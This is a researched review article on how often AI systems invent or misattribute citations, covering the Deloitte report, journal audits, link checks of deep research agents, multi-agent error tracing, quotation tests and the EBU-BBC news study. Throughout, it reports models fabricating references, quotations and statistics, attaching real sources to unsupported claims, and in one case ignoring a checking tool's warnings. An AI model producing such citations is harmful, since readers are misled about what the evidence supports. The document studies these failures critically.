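Consultants and institutions usually publish reports without journal peer review. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The Associated Press reported that October that he had found around 20 errors, including references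 to non-existent reports and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

After the *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors in August, Deloitte reviewed the document, and the government published a corrected version in October. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work, although the firm did not say that the model had caused the errors. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

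Rudge told *Guardian Australia* that the new version often replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims were not based on any particular evidence. His suspicion is reasonable, since someone who bases a claim on a source can normally restore the reference. But the *PNAS* commentary shows that a chatbot can also corrupt a reference to a source the authors had already identified.

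Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity, and Zhao and colleagues point to similar cases in government reports and court filings.

### Penalties and screening

arXiv has introduced a one-year ban for researchers who submit work with invented references, as The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports. A ban works only if someone finds the references. Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected before the ban, and found fabricated references in them at about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were not checking reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references got through.

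Peer review does not reliably remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues identified 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with references they could not match to database records, then checked the published versions. Of the references counted as fabricated, 85.3% remained. The true share may be lower if some of these works were real but missing from the databases, since reviewers would have had no reason to remove them.

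Some publishers now screen submitted manuscripts for fake references. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then checks these by hand. The organisers of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, worked with GPTZero, whose software screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to check. Grounded AI says that its tool flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published papers, which would mean that publishers already catch many of them, though the company sells this screening and so has an interest in that conclusion.

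Publishers have corrected or retracted few of the affected papers. When Topaz and colleagues carried out the *Lancet* audit, over 98% had been neither corrected nor retracted. In the *PNAS* audit, publishers had retracted 2 of 619 affected papers.

Editors also disagree about whether to retract these papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former medical journal editors, want publishers to retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz told Retraction Watch that he would retract a paper if its conclusions depend on invented references, as in one cancer-journal article where 18 of 30 references were fake. He would correct a paper with a stray invented reference. Since 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two, his rule would probably lead to far fewer retractions. It would also take more work,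 because someone would have to judge what each reference was meant to support.

### What reference checkers get wrong

Free tools can check a reference list before submission. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong DOIs, mismatched authors and works that do not exist.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
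|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the sound ones. At that rate, it would raise about 25 false alarms in a paper with 50 references, one of them invented. An author might check them all, but a journal with thousands of submissions would struggle to. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms but missed almost half the problems. It searches only three collections, mostly of computer science, and HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one conference series, so both may do better on papers of those kinds. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

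Better software could reduce these errors, which often start when a tool misreads a PDF or searches a database that lacks the work. But the databases are becoming less trustworthy. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem to exist only in other papers' reference lists. A tool that accepts such an entry as proof that the work exists will approve an invented reference.

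Even a perfect checker of this kind would show only that a work exists. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that invented references are the "tip of the iceberg". He worries more about AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. He says researchers are far from being able to detect these.

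## Whether the links in deep research reports exist and support the claims

Deep research agents mostly cite web pages, so a reader can check whether a source exists by opening the link. Some links do not work, even though these agents search for their sources instead of writing references from memory. Many of the working links lead to pages that do not support the claim.

### Dead links and invented addresses

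Rao and colleagues checked the links that ten systems gave in response to the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks in English and Chinese. Two were deep research agents, one from OpenAI and one from Google that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other eight were search-augmented chatbots: two Gemini 2.5 models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Rao and colleagues' software requested each address and classed the link as live if a page came back, or non-resolving if the site returned an error or did not answer. Error code 403 did not count as non-resolving, because sites often use it to turn away automated visitors. The software then looked up every non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of web pages. If the archive held a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link was classed as stale. If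 it held none, the link was classed as hallucinated, meaning that the system had probably invented the address.

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
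| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Across the ten systems, 5.4% to 18.5% of links did not resolve, and 3.0% to 13.3% counted as hallucinated. The combined hallucination rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the eight chatbots. Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so the 10.7% mainly reflects its results. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the chatbots' combined rate, so searching in many steps does not necessarily lead to more invented addresses. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links were stale, which suggests that it had found real pages through an out-of-date search index.

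Longer lists of links did not contain a smaller share of dead ones either. In a second test, Rao and colleagues used expert-written questions from 32 fields. GPT-5.1 produced 46 links per question, of which 8.5% did not resolve, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 11, of which 4.2% did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 28 and had the highest rate, 9.4%, ranging from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Three models are too few to establish a trend. The software also collected these links from the search tools' records, not from the finished answers, so a dead link may reflect a poor search index rather than anything the model wrote.

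Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates "conservative lower bounds", but their method does not justify this. If a real page vanished before the Wayback Machine saved it, a link to it counts as hallucinated, which makes the rate too high. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that errors in the other direction outweigh it, such as ignoring blocked links, some of which might be dead.

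Their follow-up check weakens that argument. They opened 600 doubtful links from the second test in a real browser. Of those that had returned a 403 error, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so ignoring such links misses almost no dead ones. Of the 65 links where the connection had failed, about half also led to working sites, yet they classed failed connections as non-resolving in the main count. Both results suggest the rates could be too high.

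Gaps in the archive could cause some stale links to be counted as hallucinated. As a rough calculation, suppose the archive had saved four-fifths of the pages that later vanished. The stale share of OpenAI's links would then rise from 6.6% to 8.25%, and the hallucinated share would fall from 3.5% to under 2%. For Google's agent, the hallucinated share would fall only from 13.3% to 12.0%. The large difference between the two agents would remain, but the exact rates are uncertain.

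### Having the model check its own links

Dead links are easy to detect, so a model with the right tool can remove them before the user sees the answer. Rao and colleagues released such a tool, urlhealth, which is 83 lines of code. It classes a link as live if the page loads, dead if the site returns "not found" but the archive has a copy, likely hallucinated if the site returns "not found" and the archive has no copy, and unknown for any other response.

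The researchers gave the tool to three models, which checked and replaced links as they answered 435 questions. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The starting rates differ considerably from the larger test's 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude, which is another reason not to rank models by these figures.

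The final rates leave out the unknown links, which made up 19.7% of the links GPT-5.1 proposed during the experiment. In the browser check, 11% of GPT-5.1's unknown links were dead. If that share holds here, about another 2% of its links were dead but the tool did not detect them. The improvement is still large.

A tool helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in one case over 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still bad. The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, so a model could pass by replacing an invented address with any working page on the same subject.

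### Working links to the wrong paper

Jeong (2026) checked whether the works that models cited existed and supported their claims. The models answered questions from *OpenBioRQ*, a set of 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions, such as whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. Because the questions have no agreed answer, a model cannot do well by repeating an expected source. Jeong checked citations from three downloadable models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which could search PubMed, a trial registry and eight other databases. Jeong also ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions but did not check their citations.

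Of the 4,863 citations, 0.7% had an identifier that did not exist. A judging model compared each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper, and rated 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting the claim at all, 46.7% as supporting it in part, and 37.4% as supporting it fully.

In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The claim was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed number it gave belongs to an ophthalmology study that does not mention vaccines. A reader who checks only that the number leads to a real paper would accept the citation.

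The low rate of invented identifiers may be partly due to PubMed's numbering. PubMed numbers its records more or less consecutively, so a number that a model makes up will usually belong to a real paper, most likely on an unrelated subject. Some of the "wrong paper" citations may therefore be invented numbers that happened to exist. Trial registry numbers are much sparser, so an invented one usually matches no trial. GLM-5.1's inventions were concentrated among trial numbers, which it had supplied from memory. Jeong did not test this explanation, but if it is true, the two kinds of error have a common cause. Having software copy the identifier from the database, as in Szeider's experiment, would then address both.

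The 15.9% depends on the judge, GLM-5.1, which was also one of the models under test. It rated 56.7% of its own 97 citations as unsupported, far more than for the other two models, so it did not favour itself. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the citations, the overall rate fell to 10.6%, and a small check by people without medical training flagged even fewer. Reading the full text of 149 papers gave 16.1%, so the judge probably missed little by reading only abstracts. About one in ten seems a reasonable estimate until experts have checked a sample.

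The reference answers that Jeong had a model write for the benchmark had the same problem. Nearly all of their PubMed IDs existed, but about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claims. Jeong therefore did not use those citations to grade other models.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

Long reports based on web searches appear to do worse. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in a research agent they built at the consultancy PwC, using questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Their software split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to their links, fetched the pages and recorded whether they opened. They then used a model to judge whether each page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows seven of the models.

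| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Four other commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Codex and Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 45% and 59% on whether their links supported the claims. Three open models, OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large, produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

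This agent's links failed less often than those in Google's deep research product, perhaps because the models are newer or because the agent handles addresses differently. Working links to pages on the right topic are much more common than links that support the claim. Onweller and colleagues call their last measure "factual accuracy", but it tests whether the cited page contains the claim, not whether the claim is true.

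Two features of the test could make support look rarer than it is. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no link. If the passage starts with the model's own inference and ends with a fact from the page, the inference counts as an unsupported claim. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it. The test may also have used fewer questions than the 130 the researchers describe, because the models' success rates are possible with 30 questions each but not with 130.

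Other measurements of support give quite different results. According to Rao and colleagues, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) reported that 78% of citations from OpenAI's deep research agent were accurate, as were 94% of those from Claude with search. Gaps of this size can arise from differences in what is counted. A strict count measures the share of sentences needing a source that have one supporting them, so a missing citation is a failure. A more lenient count includes only the citations that are present. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applied both to one system's reports and found 64.5% support on the strict count and 87.6% on the lenient one.

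Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls (searches or page openings) that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make, from 2 to 150. With 2 calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4's share fell to 46% with 10 calls and 17% with 150, while Opus 4.6's declined more slowly, to 58%. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and led to pages on the right topic.

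The researchers suggest that models mix up facts from different pages when they have many to combine. This is plausible, but the numbers are less reliable than the steep decline makes them look. In the main test, where leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 48%, well above its results at similar depths in this experiment, so the questions or settings must also have affected the scores. For Opus 4.6, the percentages are consistent with samples as small as 40 to 50 citations at most depths, so the differences between neighbouring depths could easily be chance. The fall from 79% to 17% is less likely to be chance. It means that a report with a long list of sources, which might look thorough, can have weaker support for each claim.

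### Which agent introduces the error

An error in a deep research report can start with any of the agents that worked on it. Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors that three open-source systems made on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. In each system, as in Anthropic's system, a lead agent produces the report from its subagents' notes. A separate search step collects pages or summarises them. One of the three, MS-Agent, also has an agent that drafts the chapters.

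The tracing starts with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but lacks one that supports it. A judging model compares the sentence with the material the lead agent received and asks up to four questions:

1. Does the material support the sentence? If not, the lead agent has hallucinated at least part of it.
2. Did the supporting material have a citation? If not, the lead agent has relied on an uncited note.
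3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the lead agent has dropped it.
4. Does the sentence carry all the citations it needs from the material? If not, its citations are insufficient.

If the sentence passes all four tests, the lead agent relayed the information correctly, and the error must have occurred earlier. The software then repeats the tests on the agent that supplied the material, and so on back to the original pages.

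| System | Models | Sentences with adequate citations | Errors that began at the lead agent | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2 as lead, Nemotron Nano 30B for research | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5 as lead, GPT-5 mini and nano below it | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b throughout | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In Nvidia's AI-Q, most errors were missing or incomplete citations that the lead agent could have carried over from its notes. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader cannot open. TrajectoryKit's lead agent repeatedly attached a made-up statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues attribute this to TrajectoryKit's weaker model, since the three systems have similar designs, but they did not test this by running one system with different models.

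The 84.7% leaves out many errors by AI-Q's other agents. In a separate sample, 70.8% of the sentences in its research notes contained an error, compared with 30.9% of those by the lead agent. Many bad notes probably never reach the report. The tracing method also works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if a subagent invents a claim and the lead agent then omits the citation, only the lead agent's error is counted. Fixing the lead agent would expose some of these earlier errors but not remove them.

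One error in AI-Q went through all three stages. The question concerned cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon, for which the US Space Force has set up a coordination office. A commercial search service returned several pages about the office and an automatic summary, according to which the office would share its tracking data with NASA and allied countries and add it to joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained these commitments.

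The research subagent repeated the plan for joint databases in its notes and attached links to two real articles. The lead agent then wrote that the Space Force planned to add tracking data to shared databases, and cited three articles. Its sentence passed the test because it matched the notes and kept their citations. The notes passed too, and only the search summary failed. A reader who opens the links will find real articles about the right office, but not the plan. A reviewing agent that compares the report with the notes would miss the error, a weakness that Rasheed and colleagues pointed out.

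Only one of AI-Q's 236 traced errors began in a search summary. Errors from the research notes were more common, and the lead agent could make them harder to spot. In one report on cloud computing, a subagent invented a procedure for scheduling servers, including commands that do not exist, and cited the official documentation. The lead agent shortened this to a general remark about scheduled limits, keeping the citation but removing the invented commands, which a specialist might have noticed.

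MS-Agent's summaries of single pages were wrong in 0.9% of sampled sentences, while AI-Q's search summaries, which combine several pages, were wrong in 62.0%. The summaries came from different software, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the decline that Onweller and colleagues found as their agents read more pages.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the subagents' notes with extracts from the pages they cited. The other added an instruction for the lead agent: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Each raised the share of adequately cited sentences from about 65% to 70% without lowering the reports' quality score. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the 5-point gain could be partly chance. There is better evidence that the added instruction worked as intended, because dropped citations fell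 from 48% to 13% of the lead agent's errors.

### Exact quotations that fall short

A chatbot could quote the supporting passage next to each claim so that readers don't have to search for it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models do this with medical guidelines. The models included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both released since July 2026. The newest models in the deep research tests above, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older.

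The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 222 clinical questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, they gave every model the same relevant sections and asked it to write a short answer, with a word-for-word quotation from a section after each clinical claim. This task is easier than deep research because the models did not have to find the sources.

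Zhang and colleagues define a claim as a sentence with at least one clinical statement that someone could check. They then use five measures:

- Citation coverage is the share of claims with a citation. A citation counts only for the claim immediately before it.
- Verbatim compliance is the share of citations whose quotation appears in the cited section. The check allows small differences in formatting and words left out with an ellipsis.
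- The claim support rate covers only claims with at least one quotation that passes this check. The strict version counts those whose quotations support every point, and the lenient version also counts partial support.
- The certified claim rate is the share of all claims with a valid quotation and full support from it.
- The supported claim rate adds the partly supported claims for which a judging model found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections supplied.

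Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them had a valid quotation. All its quotations passed the verbatim check, but they fully supported only 244 claims. That is 37.8% of the claims with a valid quotation (the strict support rate) and 37.1% of all claims (the certified claim rate). The quotations partly supported another 399 claims. For 316 of these, the judging model found the missing evidence in the sections, which brings the supported claim rate to 85.1%.

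| Model | Claims with a valid quotation | Certified claim rate | Supported claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

An exact quotation can support only part of a claim. One of Claude Opus 5's answers said that a patient should be advised about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation, copied exactly from the guideline, includes the advice, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. A reader who sees the matching words may assume that the guideline gives the starting date in the same place. The date may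 well appear elsewhere in the guideline, but the reader can't tell from the quotation.

Most of the shortfall came from added details like this one. Less often, a model turned a cautious recommendation into a firm one, applied advice for one group of patients to everyone, or presented an association as a cause. Quotations almost never contradicted the claim. The supported claim rates suggest that the stronger models usually took their claims from the sections but quoted too little of those sections.

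Sentence length explains part of the difference between models. Claude Opus 5 wrote more sentences of over 35 words than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences contain more details that need support. But it scored lower than GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models that the quotations must support every point, most improved, though a gap remained. A user could add the same instruction.

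The judging model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases. It was also one of the 14 models tested, but results from other judges showed no sign that it favoured itself.

Three models appear in both this test and that of Onweller and colleagues, and their ranking is reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first of the three when judged on whether a web page supported the claim, and last when it had to quote the supporting words exactly. GPT-5 mini went from last to first. Haiku often altered its quotations or wrote summaries without any, which lowered its score only in the quotation test. A model's score for supporting its claims therefore depends heavily on the form of citation, and does not carry over from one kind of research tool to another.

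A fully supported claim can also be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because its source may be out of date. Their collection contains a guideline from 2019 alongside others from 2025 and 2026. A model could quote the 2019 guideline exactly and still give advice that doctors have since revised.

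## News and science summaries checked against the originals

Two large studies from 2025 compared chatbots' text with the originals. In one, journalists checked answers about the news, and in the other, researchers checked summaries of scientific papers.

### How 22 broadcasters rated the answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports a test by 22 such broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The questions came from what people search for, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and some broadcasters added their own on local stories. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Broadcasters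 that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the block for the test.

The chatbots answered between 24 May and 10 June 2025. A total of 271 journalists then rated 3,062 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They applied five criteria:

- Accuracy: are the facts right, and do direct quotations match the words in the source?
- Sourcing: do the cited sources support the claims?
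- Opinion and fact: is it clear which is which, and whose opinion it is?
- Editorialisation: does the answer add a judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster?
- Context: does the answer give a non-expert enough information to understand the issue?

On each criterion, a journalist could find no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answer "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

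Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%), context (14%) and confusing opinion with fact (6%). Editorialisation affected 6% of the answers that used or named the broadcaster's content. The table shows significant issues by chatbot, with separate columns for factual errors and faulty quotations. The quotation column covers only the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation.

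| Chatbot | Any criterion | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

### What the 45% includes

Gemini's 76% is mostly due to its sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, which counted as a significant issue even if everything in the answer was true. In 54%, it named a source in a way readers could not verify. One answer about the Los Angeles fires repeatedly credited the Canadian broadcaster CBC News, but none of its five links led there.

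The EBU and BBC suspect that they caused some of Gemini's false attributions by asking it to use a particular broadcaster's reporting. When told to use CBC's reporting, Gemini may have added CBC's name without finding its articles. Users who don't name a broadcaster might therefore see fewer false attributions. Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual issues of the four chatbots. Excluding Gemini would lower the study's rate of significant sourcing issues from 31% to 18%, and its overall rate of significant issues from 45% to about 34%.

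The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the study, gives a misrepresentation rate of 45% in its full headline. This overstates what the ratings show, because the 45% also includes accurate answers that lacked a link. A narrower figure from the study better reflects whether the chatbots' text matched its source. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% had significant errors of fact or quotation in what they took from it. That is still a high rate for anyone who relies on the answer without opening the article.

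### Altered quotations and missing context

Perplexity's answer on why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike contained three faulty quotations. One altered a real statement by Sharon Graham, head of the Unite union, whom the BBC had quoted as saying that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". In Perplexity's version, they could not withstand "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The general sense is the same, but Graham did not use those words, and "mitigation" could include ways of softening the cut other than compensation. Perplexity appears to have invented the other two quotations, which it attributed to the union and the city council.

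Copilot presented an opinion as fact when Radio-Canada asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs. It answered that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had rejected, but Copilot did not attribute it to anyone. Gemini wrongly listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported what his critics said.

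An answer can also mislead with numbers that appear in its source, so checking the numbers alone can miss the error. ChatGPT replied to the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's version implies a share of 11%, but the share among the events studied was 86%.

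Feedback from the journalists suggests that checking a single answer for these errors could take several hours. Most readers will do much less checking. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% of respondents in a 2026 survey of 27 markets always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources. The 4% is a share of all respondents, including those who never use chatbots for news, so the share among users is probably higher.

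### How far the ratings can be trusted

The broadcasters have a stake in the result. They compete with chatbots for audiences, CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI over copyright, and, according to the EBU's press release, its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. Hiding the chatbots' names prevented journalists from favouring one chatbot over another, but not from being strict with all of them. A team at each broadcaster checked whether the evidence supported each "significant" rating, which should have removed some false alarms but would have caught fewer of the errors that the first journalist had missed.

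More fundamentally, the journalists did not rate any human-written articles in the same way. News organisations also make mistakes, as the EBU and BBC acknowledge, so without that comparison the 45% figure cannot show how much worse the chatbots are.

The share of answers with a significant issue also varied by broadcaster, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers per language, so chance alone would put nearly all broadcasters between about 35% and 55%. Some of the remaining variation may come from language, since answers in English were more likely to include links, and some from how strict the journalists were. The study was not designed to separate these two effects.

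The total also depended on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organisers fixed the questions well in advance, so few concerned stories that were still changing quickly, which are difficult for chatbots. Most research questions are probably closer to the one about the trade war, because they require the chatbot to weigh several sources.

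The broadcasters tested free versions, including ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. By October 2025, when the study came out, ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5.

In an earlier BBC test, with answers from December 2024, 51% of answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% of answers to the BBC's questions in the new test. The fall is too large to be chance, but the questions had changed, and the first test used paid versions of some chatbots. The share with significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second.

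The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gives the October 2025 figures, which suggests that the EBU had not published a new round by then.

The study has since been repeated in Poland, which the original did not cover. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a readership research organisation, presented the results in January 2026 and that they were close to the international ones. Markowska works for that organisation and writes about AI as a competitor to publishers, so the test may not be independent of the news industry. The results do suggest that the problems also occur in Polish.

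### How a finding becomes too general

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of the errors in the study, includes a ChatGPT answer that there had been only seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", when the number was for the UK alone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether science summaries broaden claims in a similar way. Their study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, published in *Royal Society Open Science*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts.

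A result in a scientific paper usually describes what happened to particular people at a particular time. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of statement that go further. The trial of naps described earlier can illustrate them. A careful report of its result would be: "Among the 60 students in this trial, those who napped after learning a list of words recalled more of them that evening than those who did not." A summary could widen this in three ways:

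- Present tense: "Students in the trial who nap after learning a list of words recall more of them that evening." The past tense reported what happened once, while the present tense suggests that it still happens.
- Generic statement: "Napping improves memory." The 60 students have gone, and the sentence could refer to some people, most people or everyone. It also covers long-term memory, although the trial found no difference after a week.
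- Advice: "Students should nap after studying." The researchers may have avoided a recommendation because one small trial could not justify it.

The coders classed a text as generalised if any of its results took one of these forms, and as restricted otherwise. A summary counted as over-generalised if it was generalised and its original was restricted. Two researchers coded all the texts. A third, who did not know where each summary came from, coded 100 of them, and agreement was good (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

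In one of the originals, young people with type 2 diabetes had better blood sugar control on a weekly dose of dulaglutide than on a placebo. The conclusion specified two doses and a period of 26 weeks, and said that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 summarized this by saying that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option". It omitted the doses, the period and the placebo, and the word "safe" had no basis in the quoted conclusion.

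Some cases were less serious. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers in adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary kept the patients and the comparison but used the present tense, "is associated", which was enough to count as an over-generalisation. Many readers would see no harm in that change, so the rates measure how often summaries widened a claim but cannot show how often they would have misled a reader. The journalists in the EBU–BBC study judged something closer to whether a reader would be misled.

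### Rates by model

The study used 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The medical abstracts make the better test because only 20 of them were already generalised. In the other group 88 were, which left summaries little room to generalise further. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries of medical abstracts were generalised when the prompt only asked for a summary and when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

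| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Given a simple request, Llama 3.3 over-generalised 71 of the 80 restricted abstracts. The opposite error, narrowing a general claim, was rare, and Llama 3.3 made it only twice.

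Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between Claude's summaries and the originals, and suggest using Claude to summarise science. Claude did better than most of the other models, but its newest version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over-generalised 22 abstracts and narrowed 2. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The study's main analysis combined many models, prompts and settings, and may have been too imprecise to detect the difference.

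They also conclude that newer models tend to do worse. The clearest evidence is from the two Llama models, which the researchers ran in the same way. The older one produced 51 generalised summaries and the newer one 89. Claude's count rose with each version. OpenAI's rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is weaker for the OpenAI and Claude models because the researchers ran the older versions in the table through a direct connection and the newer ones through the companies' chat websites, where a system prompt can affect the style of the answer.

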